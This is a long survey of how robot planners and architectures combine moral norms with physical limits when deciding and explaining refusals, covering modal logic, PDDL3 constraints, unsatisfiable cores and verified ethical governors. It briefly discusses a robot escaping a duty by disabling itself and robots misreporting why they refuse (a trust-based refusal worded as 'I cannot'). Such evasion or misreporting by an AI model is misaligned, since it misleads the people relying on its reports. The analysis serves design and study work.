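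In her later work, that information comes in two parts. Von Fintel (2006), in *Modality and Language*, uses a parking offence to explain why. A city bans double parking and fines anyone who does it. Robin has double-parked, so Robin must pay a fine. But in worlds where everyone obeys the traffic laws, nobody double-parks and Robin pays no fine for it. As with the spilled coffee, the solution is to rank only the worlds in which Robin has already double-parked, and in the best of these Robin pays the fine.

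Following Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, the procedure can be stated exactly. It takes a set of facts *F*, called the modal base, and a set of ideals *G*, called the ordering source:

1. Keep only the worlds in which everything in *F* is true.
2. Count world *x* as at least as good as world *y* if *x* satisfies every ideal in *G* that *y* satisfies.
3. Keep the worlds that no remaining world strictly beats.

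"Must *p*" is true if *p* holds in all the worlds left at the end, and "can *p*" or "may *p*" is true if *p* holds in at least one.

Suppose that Alice needs a computer and Pepper will bring her exactly one. There are four worlds. Pepper brings Bob's backpack with his laptop inside, Bob's tablet, the office's spare desktop computer, or the office's spare tablet. The backpack and the desktop are too heavy for Pepper. Bob hasn't agreed to lend anything, and anyone may use the office's machines. Let *c* be the capability constraint that Pepper carries nothing over its weight limit, and *n* the norm that Pepper takes nobody's belongings without permission. The same procedure can run on three different inputs:

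| Question | *F* | *G* | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can Pepper bring? | *c* | empty | Bob's tablet, spare tablet |
| What would be acceptable to bring? | empty | *n* | spare desktop, spare tablet |
| What should Pepper bring? | *c* | *n* | spare tablet |

In the first run, *c* removes the two heavy loads, and the two tablets tie because there are no ideals to rank them. The second run keeps all four worlds and uses *n* to rank them, which puts both of Bob's things below both of the office's. The third run removes the heavy loads and then ranks the office's tablet above Bob's.

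A program can read the reasons for a refusal from the first two runs. The backpack fails both, so Pepper has two reasons not to bring it. Bob's tablet fails only the second. The desktop fails only the first, so it is acceptable but out of reach, a combination that Anderson's definition could not express. The third run gives the right decision but, like the planner with two preconditions on "pick", excludes the other three machines without distinguishing between them. One procedure can therefore supply both verdicts and both reasons, but only if the program can leave out one input at a time.

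The second run still needs some of Pepper's facts about the world, such as who owns the tablet. The program has to leave out only the limits on capability, so someone has to mark which facts those are. The ranking also doesn't settle conflicts between norms. If one option satisfies only the norm about sleeping babies and another only the norm about spills, the procedure permits both unless the designer adds a priority.

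A theory of what words mean isn't necessarily a good design for a robot, and English may make the two kinds of "can" look more alike than they are. Kaufmann notes that in St'át'imcets, a Salish language, modal words specify whether the speaker is talking about, for instance, rules or evidence, but not whether something is possible or necessary. She also points out that the governor may have permission to shake hands with the prisoner when the prisoner doesn't have permission to shake hands with the governor, even though neither can physically do it without the other. A set of norms therefore has to record whom each norm addresses, which a list of acceptable worlds leaves out.

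Goranko (2020), in *How deontic logic ought to be*, objects to mixing the two kinds of statement. He argues that propositions, norms and actions have different logical properties, and that combining them freely produces many of deontic logic's absurd results. He proposes a "many-sorted" logic, in which each kind of expression has its own type. I think this is a good argument for separate representations, but it doesn't show that separate reasoners are needed, because a program can check types and still draw every conclusion with one set of procedures.

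### Ought implies can

Many philosophers hold that an agent ought to do something only if it can, a principle often attributed to Kant. In Anderson's system this is a theorem, O*p* → ◇*p*, where ◇ means "possibly". Some possible world contains no violation, and any obligatory *p* is true in that world, so *p* is possible. Kratzer's procedure gives the same result whenever *F* includes the robot's limits, because it then uses the norms to rank only worlds the robot can reach.

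What a robot ought to do depends partly on its physical limits. If a robot finds a patient on the floor and its arms are too weak to lift her, it ought to call a nurse. With stronger arms, it might have an obligation to help her up. But adding or deleting a norm never changes the answer to the first question in the table, because the run that answers it uses no norms. A component that works out what the robot can do therefore needs no information about norms, but one that works out what the robot ought to do does need information about physical limits, as the case of the settled spill showed.

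"Reachable" has to mean what the robot could do, which may differ from what it will do. If the program treats its own predicted choice as a fact, only one world remains reachable, and whatever the robot is about to do becomes obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this kind of problem as "deontic collapse". Von Fintel makes a corresponding point about language, that to say what someone ought to do, we may have to set aside our knowledge that they won't do it.

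The principle is open to dispute. Kaufmann reports the philosopher Mark Schroeder's distinction between the deliberative "ought", used in advice to someone deciding what to do, and the evaluative "ought", as in "there ought to be world peace". Only the deliberative use implies "can". The second and third runs in the table differ in roughly this way, because bringing the desktop would be fine but telling Pepper to do it would be no use.

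Inability is harder to handle when the robot causes it. Suppose a robot must deliver medicine at eight, but at six it ignores its charger and lets its battery run down. At eight it can't move, so by this principle it has no obligation to deliver anything, and a robot could escape any duty by disabling itself first. But at six it could still have charged, and in the best worlds it could reach then, it charged and delivered the medicine. It broke an obligation at that point, and a program that marks steps as well as states can record when it did so. At eight, the useful instruction is to alert a nurse. Whether the robot still ought to deliver the medicine seems to me to make little difference to its design, provided the record of the violation is kept.

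Sometimes a robot can't meet an obligation even though there was no earlier fault. Suppose it promises Alice a parcel by noon, and then the only lift breaks down. It can't keep the promise, but it should tell her, and perhaps apologise. If the breakdown had cancelled the obligation, it would be unclear why the robot should do either. One answer is to add a norm that anyone who can't keep a promise should say so. Inability triggers this norm, but the program must also keep a record of the original promise. Kratzer's procedure allows this because a broken lift removes worlds from consideration but leaves the list of norms unchanged. If a designer enforced "ought implies can" by deleting every norm the robot couldn't satisfy, that would also delete the reason for telling Alice.

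### Rules with "unless"

The curtain rule from the care home is a SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule. Philosophers, lawyers and other experts write these rules in ordinary language, and Troquard and colleagues compile them into forms that existing programs can process.

Troquard and colleagues argue that "Open the curtains unless the user is undressed" suggests, but does not strictly mean, that the robot should leave them closed if the user is undressed. Similarly, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" is compatible with her attending remotely from Rome. They therefore translate "*A* unless *B*" as "if not *B*, then *A*", and use "in which case" to specify what happens when *B* is true. Even with a long chain of exceptions, the length of the compiled rule is at most roughly the square of the original's.

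Deciding whether a set of these rules implies an obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Deciding whether one statement implies another in ordinary propositional logic is also coNP-complete, so adding norms does not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

Troquard and colleagues also write the curtain rule as an *answer set program*, a list of facts and if-then rules for which a solver finds consistent sets of conclusions. One line reads

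`o(Y) :- a(X,Y), d(X).`

The robot is obliged to open *Y* if user *X* asks for it and is dressed. Given a request from a highly distressed user, and no fact saying that this user was dressed, the solver clingo returned an obligation to open the curtains.

The choice of language affects what the robot does when it lacks information. In an answer set program, "not dressed" holds whenever the program can't derive that the user is dressed. If the camera fails and the user isn't highly distressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed. In classical logic, no obligation to open them or to leave them closed would follow. Treating missing information as false suits this rule, but it would be dangerous in "serve the meal unless the guest is allergic", because the robot would treat an unrecorded allergy as no allergy.

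These programs give only indirect evidence about combining norms with physical limits, because the experts account for the robot's capabilities in advance, by listing what it can do and revising any rule that conflicts with the list. When the robot is running, the solver works out its obligations and can pass them to a planner, which must work out how to fulfil them. The final wording can also obscure whether the robot is unable to do something or forbidden to do it. In a Prolog version, the robot explains a purely social reason with a sentence beginning "I can't open curtains".

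A designer could nevertheless add a physical limit to the same answer set program:

`unable(Y) :- jammed(Y).`

If a dressed user asks the robot to open the curtains and the rail then jams, the solver returns both `o(curtains)` and `unable(curtains)`. Another rule could make the robot call for help whenever both appear. The solver treats the two lines the same way, but their different names let the robot explain that it would open the curtains if the rail worked. One reasoning engine can therefore handle both norms and physical limits, as long as the designer supplies them as two inputs the program can tell apart.

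## Robots that plan with norms and physical limits in one solver

Briggs and Scheutz's Nao ran on DIARC, a software architecture for robots. Its goal manager, which chooses what the robot does next, originally followed norms using a list of forbidden actions and states. According to *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (Jackson, Li and colleagues, 2021), the goal manager never took an action on the list, or one it knew would directly cause a listed state. The list applied everywhere, so a robot forbidden to take pictures in a washroom could not take them in a corridor either. The goal manager also looked only one action ahead, so a robot could accept an order and find out halfway through that it wasn't allowed to finish.

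Jackson and colleagues connected the goal manager to a planner that works out the whole sequence of actions in advance and handles norms together with physical preconditions.

### No pictures in the washroom

They write a norm as *C* ⇒ op(*x*), where *C* is a context, *x* is a state or an action, and op is "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligated". The planner translates the norm into a formula that must be true at every step *k* of the plan:

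*x* is forbidden in *C*: for every *k*, ¬(*C<sub>k</sub>* ∧ *x<sub>k</sub>*)

*x* is obligated in *C*: for every *k*, ¬(*C<sub>k</sub>* ∧ ¬*x<sub>k</sub>*)

When the context holds, the first formula excludes any step at which the forbidden thing is true, and the second excludes any step at which the obligatory thing is missing. Jackson and colleagues give no formula for "permitted", and the planner doesn't need one, because it may do anything that no constraint excludes. But a permission therefore can't cancel a prohibition the way a defeater can in defeasible logic, so the designer has to write every exception into *C*.

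The formula for obligations is stricter than the English word. If the robot is obligated to mop when there is a spill, the formula excludes every step at which there is a spill and the robot isn't mopping, including the steps in which it fetches the mop, so the planner finds no plan. PDDL3, the planning language that Jackson and colleagues use, has operators better suited to repairs. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) defines `sometime-after`, which requires that whenever one condition holds, another holds at that moment or later, and `always-within`, which adds a deadline.

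PDDL3 also keeps constraints of this kind apart from preconditions. A precondition applies only to the state in which the robot acts, while a constraint can apply to every state the plan passes through. Gerevini and Long wanted designers to be able to express legal requirements and operating procedures as constraints, and they describe these as "not physical limitations". This comes close to separate representations, but not every constraint is a norm. Gerevini and Long also suggest using constraints to steer a planner away from inefficient plans, so a robot that treated every constraint as a norm would sometimes cite a moral rule that nobody had made.

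The planner combines the goal, the actions and the norms into one formula and passes it to a solver. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values define a plan. If no such values exist, the solver returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a set of constraints that cannot all be true at once.

Jackson and colleagues tested the system on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot without arms, in four places: a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom. In each one, the robot received an order to report the occupants, which required it to make a noise to get people's attention and then take a picture. The only norm was that it must not take pictures in the washroom. The planner got the robot's location from a program that recognises places from laser scans.

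In the corridor, the lab and the study room, the planner returned the three actions in order. In the washroom, it returned a core showing that taking a picture is incompatible with being there. The noise of calling for everyone's attention was allowed there, so a robot that checked only its next action would have made the call before finding that it couldn't take the picture.

This small demonstration used one order and one norm. To avoid gathering students during the COVID-19 pandemic, Jackson and colleagues played back recorded laser data, and the robot planned its actions without carrying them out. They left turning the core into a spoken refusal for later work. People also had to supply the norms and the list of possible places in advance.

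The norm's encoding could cause problems in a longer task. PDDL3 constraints describe states rather than actions, so the system automatically gives each action an effect recording that it was done. The norm then excludes any state in which the robot is in the washroom and "did take picture" is true. Unless something resets that fact, a robot that photographs the corridor cannot then plan to enter the washroom, even to deliver soap. The problem did not arise in the test because none of its three actions moves the robot.

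### When the camera is broken too

Jackson and colleagues tested an order that only a norm blocked. Suppose, as an extension of their example that they did not test, that the camera is also broken. Without the time steps, the planner now has six constraints:

| | Label | Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | The robot reports the occupants | *r* |
| 2 | Task | A report needs a picture | *r* → *p* |
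| 3 | Fact | The robot is in the washroom | *w* |
| 4 | Norm | No pictures in the washroom | ¬(*w* ∧ *p*) |
| 5 | Fact | The camera is broken | *b* |
| 6 | Capability | A broken camera takes no pictures | *b* → ¬*p* |

Constraints 1 and 2 together require a picture. Constraints 3 and 4 together rule it out, as do 5 and 6. A core is *minimal* if removing any one of its constraints ends the contradiction. The two minimal cores here are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 5, 6}.

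One contradiction is enough to prove that no plan exists, so a solver can stop at the first core it finds. If that core involves the camera, the robot will give the broken camera as its reason for refusing. The person may then repair the camera and repeat the order, and the robot will refuse again because of the norm, which applied all along. If the solver finds the norm's core first, the person may send the robot to photograph the study room instead, which it can't do either because its camera is broken.

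The core the solver returns may not even be minimal. Jackson and colleagues cite the solver Z3, whose developers, Z3Prover, explain in *Add note about minimized unsat cores to C API docs* that it doesn't minimise cores by default and that doing so takes extra computation. A core with all six constraints would include both obstacles, but the robot couldn't tell from it whether each obstacle alone would block the order.

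Listing every minimal core solves this. Liffiton, Previti and colleagues (2015), in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration*, describe an algorithm called MARCO that does so for any type of constraint (MUS stands for "minimal unsatisfiable subset"). It keeps track of which subsets of the constraints it has not yet explored, and repeats these steps until none remain:

1. Pick an unexplored subset and ask the solver whether it is consistent.
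2. If it isn't, take out constraints for as long as the contradiction remains. The result is a minimal core. Cross off every subset that contains it.
3. If it is consistent, add constraints until any further one would cause a contradiction. Cross off every subset of the result.

Suppose MARCO starts with all six constraints. Removing 1 or 2 would end the contradiction, so both stay. The contradiction remains after removing 3 and then 4, but 5 and 6 have to stay, so the first core is {1, 2, 5, 6}. The next subset MARCO tries must leave out at least one of these four. If it leaves out 5, the other five constraints still contradict each other, and removing 6 gives the second core, {1, 2, 3, 4}. All the remaining subsets are consistent.

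A program can use the labels to word the refusal. Z3 returns a core as a subset of the assumptions the program gave it, so a designer can include each assumption's label in its name. One core contains a capability constraint and the other a norm, so the robot can mention both.

Two labels are too few, because some preconditions, such as constraint 2, describe how the task works rather than a weakness of the robot. If the designer labelled every precondition as a capability constraint, both cores would contain one, and the robot's explanation would partly attribute the refusal to its abilities when the reason was entirely privacy. A full planner also has a copy of the norm for each step of the plan. These copies should share a label, and MARCO should add or remove them as a group, or it will find the same reason again at every step.

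The number of minimal cores can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. MARCO produces them at a fairly steady rate, so a robot could stop after a second and report the cores it had found, though it couldn't be sure it had every reason. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) describes an older algorithm, CAMUS, which first computes *minimal correction sets* and then derives the cores from them. A minimal correction set is a set of constraints whose removal makes the rest consistent, with no constraint removed unnecessarily. Each minimal core contains at least one constraint from every correction set, and dropping any constraint from the core would leave it with none from at least one of those sets.

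Correction sets are useful to a robot because they show what would have to change. With the broken camera, the six sets are {1}, {2}, {3, 5}, {3, 6}, {4, 5} and {4, 6}. The person could withdraw the order (1) or accept a report without a picture (2). They could also have the camera repaired and either ask about a different room (3 and 5) or get the privacy norm waived (4 and 5). The other two sets would require a broken camera to take pictures. The labels show which options are open. Anyone with a spare camera can fix 5, but only someone with the authority can waive 4, and nobody can waive 6.

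Cores also distinguish two situations that are easy to confuse. Suppose the camera works but the microphone, which the robot could also use to count people, is broken. There is now only one minimal core, which contains both the norm against pictures and the limit on hearing. Either repairing the microphone or waiving the norm would be enough, whereas in the earlier case the person had to deal with both obstacles. A component that checked only feasibility would accept the order because the robot can take a picture, and one that checked only norms would accept it because the robot may listen. The conflict appears only when one procedure considers both kinds of constraint together, which is a good reason not to separate the reasoners completely.

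### Rules for roles and rules for knives

Jackson and colleagues write their norms in terms of what a particular robot can do. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) goes further in separating norms from a robot's abilities. It groups norms with roles, actions and artifacts (the objects involved) in an *institution*, which doesn't mention any particular robot or person. In football, for example, the goalkeeper must defend the goal, whoever the goalkeeper is.

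The physical side is a *domain*. It lists the agents, objects and behaviours, and includes a set of triples showing which agent can perform which behaviour with which object. A *grounding* connects the domain to the normative side. When children play football in a meadow, the grounding makes one child the goalkeeper and two trees the goalposts. It acts as a constitutive norm, since the trees now count as a goal.

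Before planning, a program checks whether the grounding is *admissible*, meaning that each agent is capable of the actions its role makes obligatory and each role has the right number of agents. An admissible grounding doesn't guarantee that a plan exists, because an agent may be capable of every obligatory action but unable to finish them all before a deadline. The second check, *adherence*, tests whether a whole course of events satisfies every norm.

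Tomic and colleagues tried this with a children's game in which a runner visits letters marked on the floor and says a word beginning with each one, while a catcher gives chase. One of their robots could drive to any letter. The other could only follow a trail of radio tags towards the runner, so it could only be the catcher. Making it the runner would fail the admissibility check on capability alone. With the first robot as runner and the second as catcher, the planner produced a plan that followed the norms, and the robots carried it out. Tomic and colleagues changed only the grounding to let a child play the runner.

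Tomic and colleagues translate norms into constraints on what happens over time, and an existing planner searches for a course of events that satisfies both these and the physical constraints. Norms and physical limits are therefore represented separately but reasoned about together. The main benefit they claim is that the same list of norms works for different robots and for people, which is unrelated to refusals. Their tests were demonstrations of games and plans that worked, so they provide little evidence of how well the system would explain a failure.

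Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (HRI stands for human-robot interaction), took the opposite approach and used one format for everything. An *affordance* is something that an object allows an agent to do, as a knife allows cutting. They extend the idea to social and ethical affordances, such as whether it is acceptable to pick up a knife by its handle when someone is waiting to take it. All their rules have the form

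*f* ∧ *c* ⇒<sub>[α, β]</sub> *a*

If an object has feature *f* in context *c*, it has affordance *a*. The interval [α, β], where α and β lie between 0 and 1, expresses uncertainty about this rule. An interval of [1, 1] means the rule always holds, and [0, 1] means nothing is known about it.

In one example, a person in a kitchen asks for something to cut a tomato. The rule that sharp-edged objects in a kitchen are good for cutting has the interval [0.8, 1]. The robot's vision system assigns 0.95 to the knife having a sharp edge, and the robot is certain it is in a kitchen. The program multiplies 0.95, 1 and 0.8 to get 0.76, so the interval for cutting with the knife is [0.76, 1]. The robot can use the same kind of calculation to decide how to hold the knife. Normally it should grasp the blade and offer the handle, but if the blade is dirty it may hold the handle.

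The shared format is ambiguous for norms. For a physical rule, 0.8 is how sure the robot can be. For a rule about manners, a designer might use 0.8 because they are unsure of the custom, or because they are sure of it but consider it minor. The robot should respond differently in each case, since asking someone could resolve the uncertainty but wouldn't make a minor custom more important.

Sarathy and colleagues supplement the shared format with another program that compares the situation with remembered ones before each action. When the robot is about to approach someone from behind with a knife, the closest match is an attack with a baseball bat, with a similarity score of 0.4465. A surprise with flowers scores 0.4285, and a cook who warns people while carrying a hot saucepan scores 0.2910. Because the closest match is morally unacceptable, the robot changes its plan and speaks before it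 approaches, which makes the saucepan the closest match. If the flowers had scored just over 0.018 higher, the robot would have walked up silently with the knife. The paper is a proposal with a worked example, so it offers no evidence of how often such a check would go wrong.

### Norms with a price

Jackson's planner treats every norm as a hard constraint, so the robot can't plan to break one even when every other option is worse. The obvious alternative is to keep physical limits hard and make norms soft, so that the planner can break a norm but incurs a penalty. Softening physical limits doesn't help in a plan the robot will carry out, because the robot can't drive through a locked door whatever the penalty.

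In PDDL3, a designer marks a soft constraint as a "preference" and gives each violation a weight. Suppose a care-home robot can reach the kitchen in 100 seconds by the corridor or in 40 seconds through a resident's private room, and entering the room carries a penalty equal to 70 seconds. The route through the room then totals 110, so the robot takes the corridor.

But if a cleaner's trolley slows the corridor route to 130 seconds, the time saved outweighs the penalty and the robot goes through the private room, although nothing about the resident's privacy has changed. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) notes that a designer who uses a penalty proportional to the violation has to tune it against the planner's main objective.

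*Strict priority* avoids this. The planner finds the plans with the fewest violations, then chooses the fastest of them. The same solver can do this. According to Microsoft's *Combining Objectives*, Z3 by default satisfies objectives in the order the designer declares them, and one group of soft constraints can take precedence over another. The table compares the methods, with a penalty of 70 for the weighted sum. Physical limits are hard constraints in every column.

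| Situation | Weighted sum | Strict priority | Hard norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor takes 100 seconds | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor |
| Corridor takes 130 seconds | Private room | Corridor | Corridor |
| Corridor blocked | Private room | Private room | No plan |
| Corridor blocked and private room locked | No plan | No plan | No plan |

In the third row, the private room is the only way through, and under both soft methods the robot enters it for any errand, even to deliver a magazine. To prevent this, the designer has to include leaving the errand undone as an option. Under strict priority, the norm must then rank either above or below the errand. The robot will either refuse to cross the room even to bring someone urgent medicine, if privacy always comes first, or cross it to deliver the magazine, if errands do.

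A weighted sum does better here. If failing to deliver the magazine adds 20 to the sum and failing to deliver the medicine adds 500, the robot gives up on the magazine but crosses the room with the medicine, because crossing adds 110. A designer could get the same result from strict priority by ranking urgent errands above privacy and privacy above ordinary errands. Strict priority seems the better choice for a norm like this one, because residents can easily check the ranking and a trolley in the corridor can't change it. But it works only if somebody can rank the errands in advance.

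Weights can work like a strict ranking if they are far enough apart. Gerevini and Long give an example with weights of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third preferences scores 11, and one that violates the second and third scores 6, so the planner chooses the plan with the lower score. The first preference outranks the other two together because 10 is more than 5 + 1, but only if each preference counts once. In PDDL3, the count depends on where the designer writes "for every". A rule against waking people can count as a single violation however many wake up, or as a separate violation for each person. If each person counts separately and the weight is 1, waking eleven residents would add more to the score than one violation with a weight of 10.

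Soft norms also seem to offer a simple way to tell the two reasons for refusal apart without computing unsatisfiable cores. If the planner can break any norm for a penalty and there is still no plan, the cause must be something else, such as a physical limit. If its best plan includes a violation, the robot can do what it was told, but only by breaking a norm.

A planner with soft norms can miss the moral reason against an action that is also physically impossible. If a robot's camera is broken and using it in a washroom would violate a privacy norm, the planner finds no plan because of the broken camera and never considers the norm. To detect the violation, it would have to plan again as if the camera worked. Kratzer's procedure also required a run without the capability limits. Treating a physical limit as soft is therefore useful for explaining a decision, but not for choosing what to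 do.

### Planners from 2026

Recent systems still tend to combine norms and physical limits. In *WSM-Aware HRI*, Zhang et al. (2026) discuss a robot that has to enter a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door. The robot might navigate there perfectly and still violate the occupant's privacy. They treat the sign as part of the state of the world, so the robot points it out to the user before going in. The same mechanism handles an order to turn off lights that are already off. In both cases the robot needs to stop and tell the user something, but an unnecessary order and an intrusive one call for different explanations, and the shared mechanism doesn't distinguish between them.

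Unlike a rule posted on a sign, most norms are unwritten, and a solver can follow only those that someone has given it. Replacing the solver with a general-purpose AI model doesn't remove this difficulty. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) had three such models plan everyday tasks in simulated scenes. In tasks that involved staying out of a private room, the models complied 0.7 percent of the time without being told the rule and 71.3 percent of the time when the instructions stated it.

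*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi et al., 2026) derives its norms from records of how people drove robots and cars. All the records show acceptable behaviour, so *EvoPlan* creates bad examples by altering them, for instance by making the robot go faster or pass closer to people. A program then searches for a formula that the original records satisfy and the altered ones don't. From recordings of robots on pavements, it found 17 conditions that must always hold. One requires at least 0.48 metres of clearance. Another requires 0.6 metres unless at least three people are around, and this exception for crowds is written in ordinary logic.

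These formulas can also include a minimum battery level, so one formula could contain both a norm and a physical limit. Neither would be labelled as a norm or a limit, because the records contain only what people did, not why. The 0.48 metres might be for courtesy or to avoid collisions.

Nukapotula and colleagues also used driving rules learned in this way to correct an AI model driving a simulated car. Whenever the model's next action would break the rules and another road user was close, their program substituted another action. The program could either always choose the action that best satisfied the rules or also give some weight to the model's own preference. There were 14 collisions without corrections, 4 with the strict version, and 5 when the model's preference had a weight of 0.05. The difference between 4 and 5 is too small to favour either version. The best overall driving score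 came with a weight of 0.30, so the strictest setting isn't always the best at the task.

In five simulated factory missions with 9 to 15 people walking around, the robot had one collision, when a dense group of people kept it from finding an acceptable new plan in time. The constraint covers only the robot's own choices, not what the people around it do.

When the robot can't continue, Nukapotula and colleagues' system adds a fact, such as "route-blocked", to the planning problem and plans again. It does this for both failures of movement and violations of the learned rules. That fact is enough for a planner to look for another route. But if there isn't one, the robot can only explain that the route was blocked, whether by a stack of pallets or by two people having a conversation it shouldn't drive through.

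## Robots that check norms in a separate component

In 2015, six years before Jackson and colleagues gave DIARC a planner that handles norms and preconditions together, Briggs and Scheutz had the architecture check them in different components. They listed five conditions that a robot should consider before it accepts an order to do X:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X now, and is it normally able to?
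3. Goal priority and timing: is it able to do X right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do X?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing X violate a norm?

A component that stores the robot's beliefs handles the last two conditions by applying logical rules. The most important rule turns an obligation into a goal:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

An agent adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and has no permission to leave it undone. An order from a supervisor normally creates the obligation. The only norm in the demonstration permits any agent to leave unsafe actions undone. Under the rule for adopting goals, the robot always uses this permission, so it can't agree to do an unsafe job, unlike a human colleague with the same permission.

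The program runs its checks in a different sequence from the list. Once it has recognised an order, it looks up whether the robot knows how to carry it out, then applies the rule above. The goal manager starts the action only if the rule produces a goal, and the program then looks for a report of failure. The robot therefore checks norms before it finds out, by trying, whether it is physically able to carry out the order.

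This explains why the Nao at the edge of the raised surface gave two different refusals. The first time, the robot hadn't yet stored the missing support as a belief, so the rule produced a goal. By the second time it had, so the rule produced none. The promise "I will catch you" created an exception to the rule that walking off the edge might harm the robot. Walking no longer counted as unsafe, so the robot was no longer permitted to refuse.

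But the walking program should then have switched on the sonar, detected no support and failed again, because the promise didn't change what was under the robot's feet. Briggs and Scheutz report that the robot walked, but don't explain why the sonar check no longer stopped it. If the missing support had made the robot unable to walk, a promise couldn't have changed that. The sonar check was a safety norm, but it was in the component that carries out actions, so the robot reported it as an inability.

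DIARC distinguished the reasons for refusing an order by the route the order took through the program, but the same fact could block either route. To describe such a fact correctly, the robot needs a label on the check itself that marks it as a norm or a capability constraint, and dividing the checks between two components does not provide that label.

### The same architecture with the checks in another order

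*Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) demonstrates a later version of DIARC on two robots. When a robot receives an order, the system checks in turn whether the speaker is authorised to give it, whether the robot is capable of carrying it out, whether the robot is obliged or permitted to do so, and whether the order conforms to the robot's norms.

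The capability check looks for a step that the robot can't perform, while the norm check chains rules together. A person taught a robot with wheels and no legs to squat by listing four steps: raise your arms, crouch down, stand up, lower your arms. When the person then ordered a squat, the robot went through the steps and refused because it did not know how to crouch. If its database had recorded that it was unable to crouch, it would have given that as the reason. When the robot held a knife in its raised arms with a person in front of it, it inferred that letting go might harm the person, that this made letting go unsafe, and that it therefore should not let go.

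Moral norms and physical limits are nevertheless both stored as preconditions of actions. Scheutz and colleagues implement the safety norm as a precondition of every action. Handing something over also requires that using the object be proper, which stopped a robot from giving away a mug that belonged to Ravenna. In both cases the robot said "I should not". But when a person told a robot to walk backward, it answered that it could not, because it had no rear sensors. Scheutz and colleagues class this refusal as a safety obligation, and the robot was able to walk backward. The precondition was that it must either have rear sensors or believe that the area behind it is safe. When the person assured it that the area was safe, the robot replied that it did not trust them. Assurance from someone it trusted would have been enough, but a person who heard only its first answer would think that it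 needed new hardware.

The order of the checks also matters when two reasons apply. Suppose the robot's gripper has jammed around the knife and someone orders it to let go. The robot would object that letting go is unsafe if it used the 2015 order, but would mention the jammed gripper if it used the 2022 order. Scheutz and colleagues acknowledge that reasons can overlap and that a robot would need further processing to decide what to say.

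A simple remedy is to run the remaining checks even after one has failed. This is easier with separate checks than with a single solver, which has to search for every minimal core. But separate checks miss obstacles that block an action only in combination, such as a broken microphone and a norm against using the camera, because each check passes on its own.

### Supervisors that simulate what will happen

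In DIARC, the norm check is one step in deciding whether to accept an order. A *supervisor* is more separate. It checks or filters the actions proposed by the robot's existing decision method, without changing that method. An early example is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor (2008), designed for armed robots. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a governor as determining, while the robot is running, whether an action is required, permitted or prohibited. The paper calls this approach myopic because it considers only the immediate reaction at each step.

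Alan Winfield's consequence engine simulates each action available to the robot. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a scenario in which a person is walking towards a hole. The engine scores the predicted outcome of each action for the person and the robot, for example 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine passes on all the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it passes on only those with the lowest score for the person. A robot that normally has to avoid collisions will therefore bump into someone to stop them falling into the hole.

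Winfield's group tested this with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, some of which played the people. The robot being tested tried to reach a target without falling into the hole itself, and could make the people swerve by driving towards them. With one person in danger, it rescued that person every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent. The result depended partly on which person moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach both, so most of the failures are little evidence of how good its ethics were.

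The program that ran on the e-pucks gave each action a single weighted score that combined its distance from the target with the danger to the robot and the people, so the ethics wasn't really separate. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine as a distinct component. A simulation predicts the outcomes of every action. The engine keeps the actions with the least total harm to humans, then narrows those to the ones with the least harm to robots. Another part of the program then picks the remaining action that ends nearest the target.

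They note that suitable weights in the original sum would produce the same choices. The separation was useful because it made the engine easier to *verify*, which means proving that the engine has a stated property. They used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program. This required a finite world, so they replaced the laboratory with a five-by-five grid containing a hole in the middle and two humans, who each had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

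The model checker proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that no human ever fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved something weaker:

□(B(*danger*) ∧ B(*path*)) → □¬B(*fallen*)

Here □ means "always", and B means that the robot believes what follows. Roughly, if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that they have fallen in. The ethical guarantee includes a physical condition, the safe path, because nobody can prove that a robot will rescue a person it can't reach. The property concerns only the robot's beliefs, so it still holds if the robot's sensors fail to detect a fall.

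Simulation may also leave out some of the robot's possible actions. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the e-puck version divided the space around the robot into a grid and evaluated every possible action, while a later version for Nao robots evaluated only a sample. If the only action that would save someone isn't in the sample, the engine can't choose it, however well it ranks outcomes.

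### What a proof can cover

A verified agent can also use ranked principles instead of scores, as in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), which the survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) summarises. The agent has a set of plans and an ethical policy that puts its principles in a strict order. The model checker confirms that the agent follows this order whenever it selects a plan. For example, if injuring someone ranks as worse than damaging property, an agent that can stop only by hitting a person or a fence must choose the fence.

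Such a proof covers the selection of a plan but doesn't show that the ranking is right or that the agent has noticed the person. Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask what properties a machine ethics system should have, given that some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They don't believe that asking the people affected for their values is enough to guarantee that the system is correct. One alternative to proof, which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) attributes to Anderson and colleagues, is to compare the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This tests the content of the principles but covers only the dilemmas somebody thinks to include.

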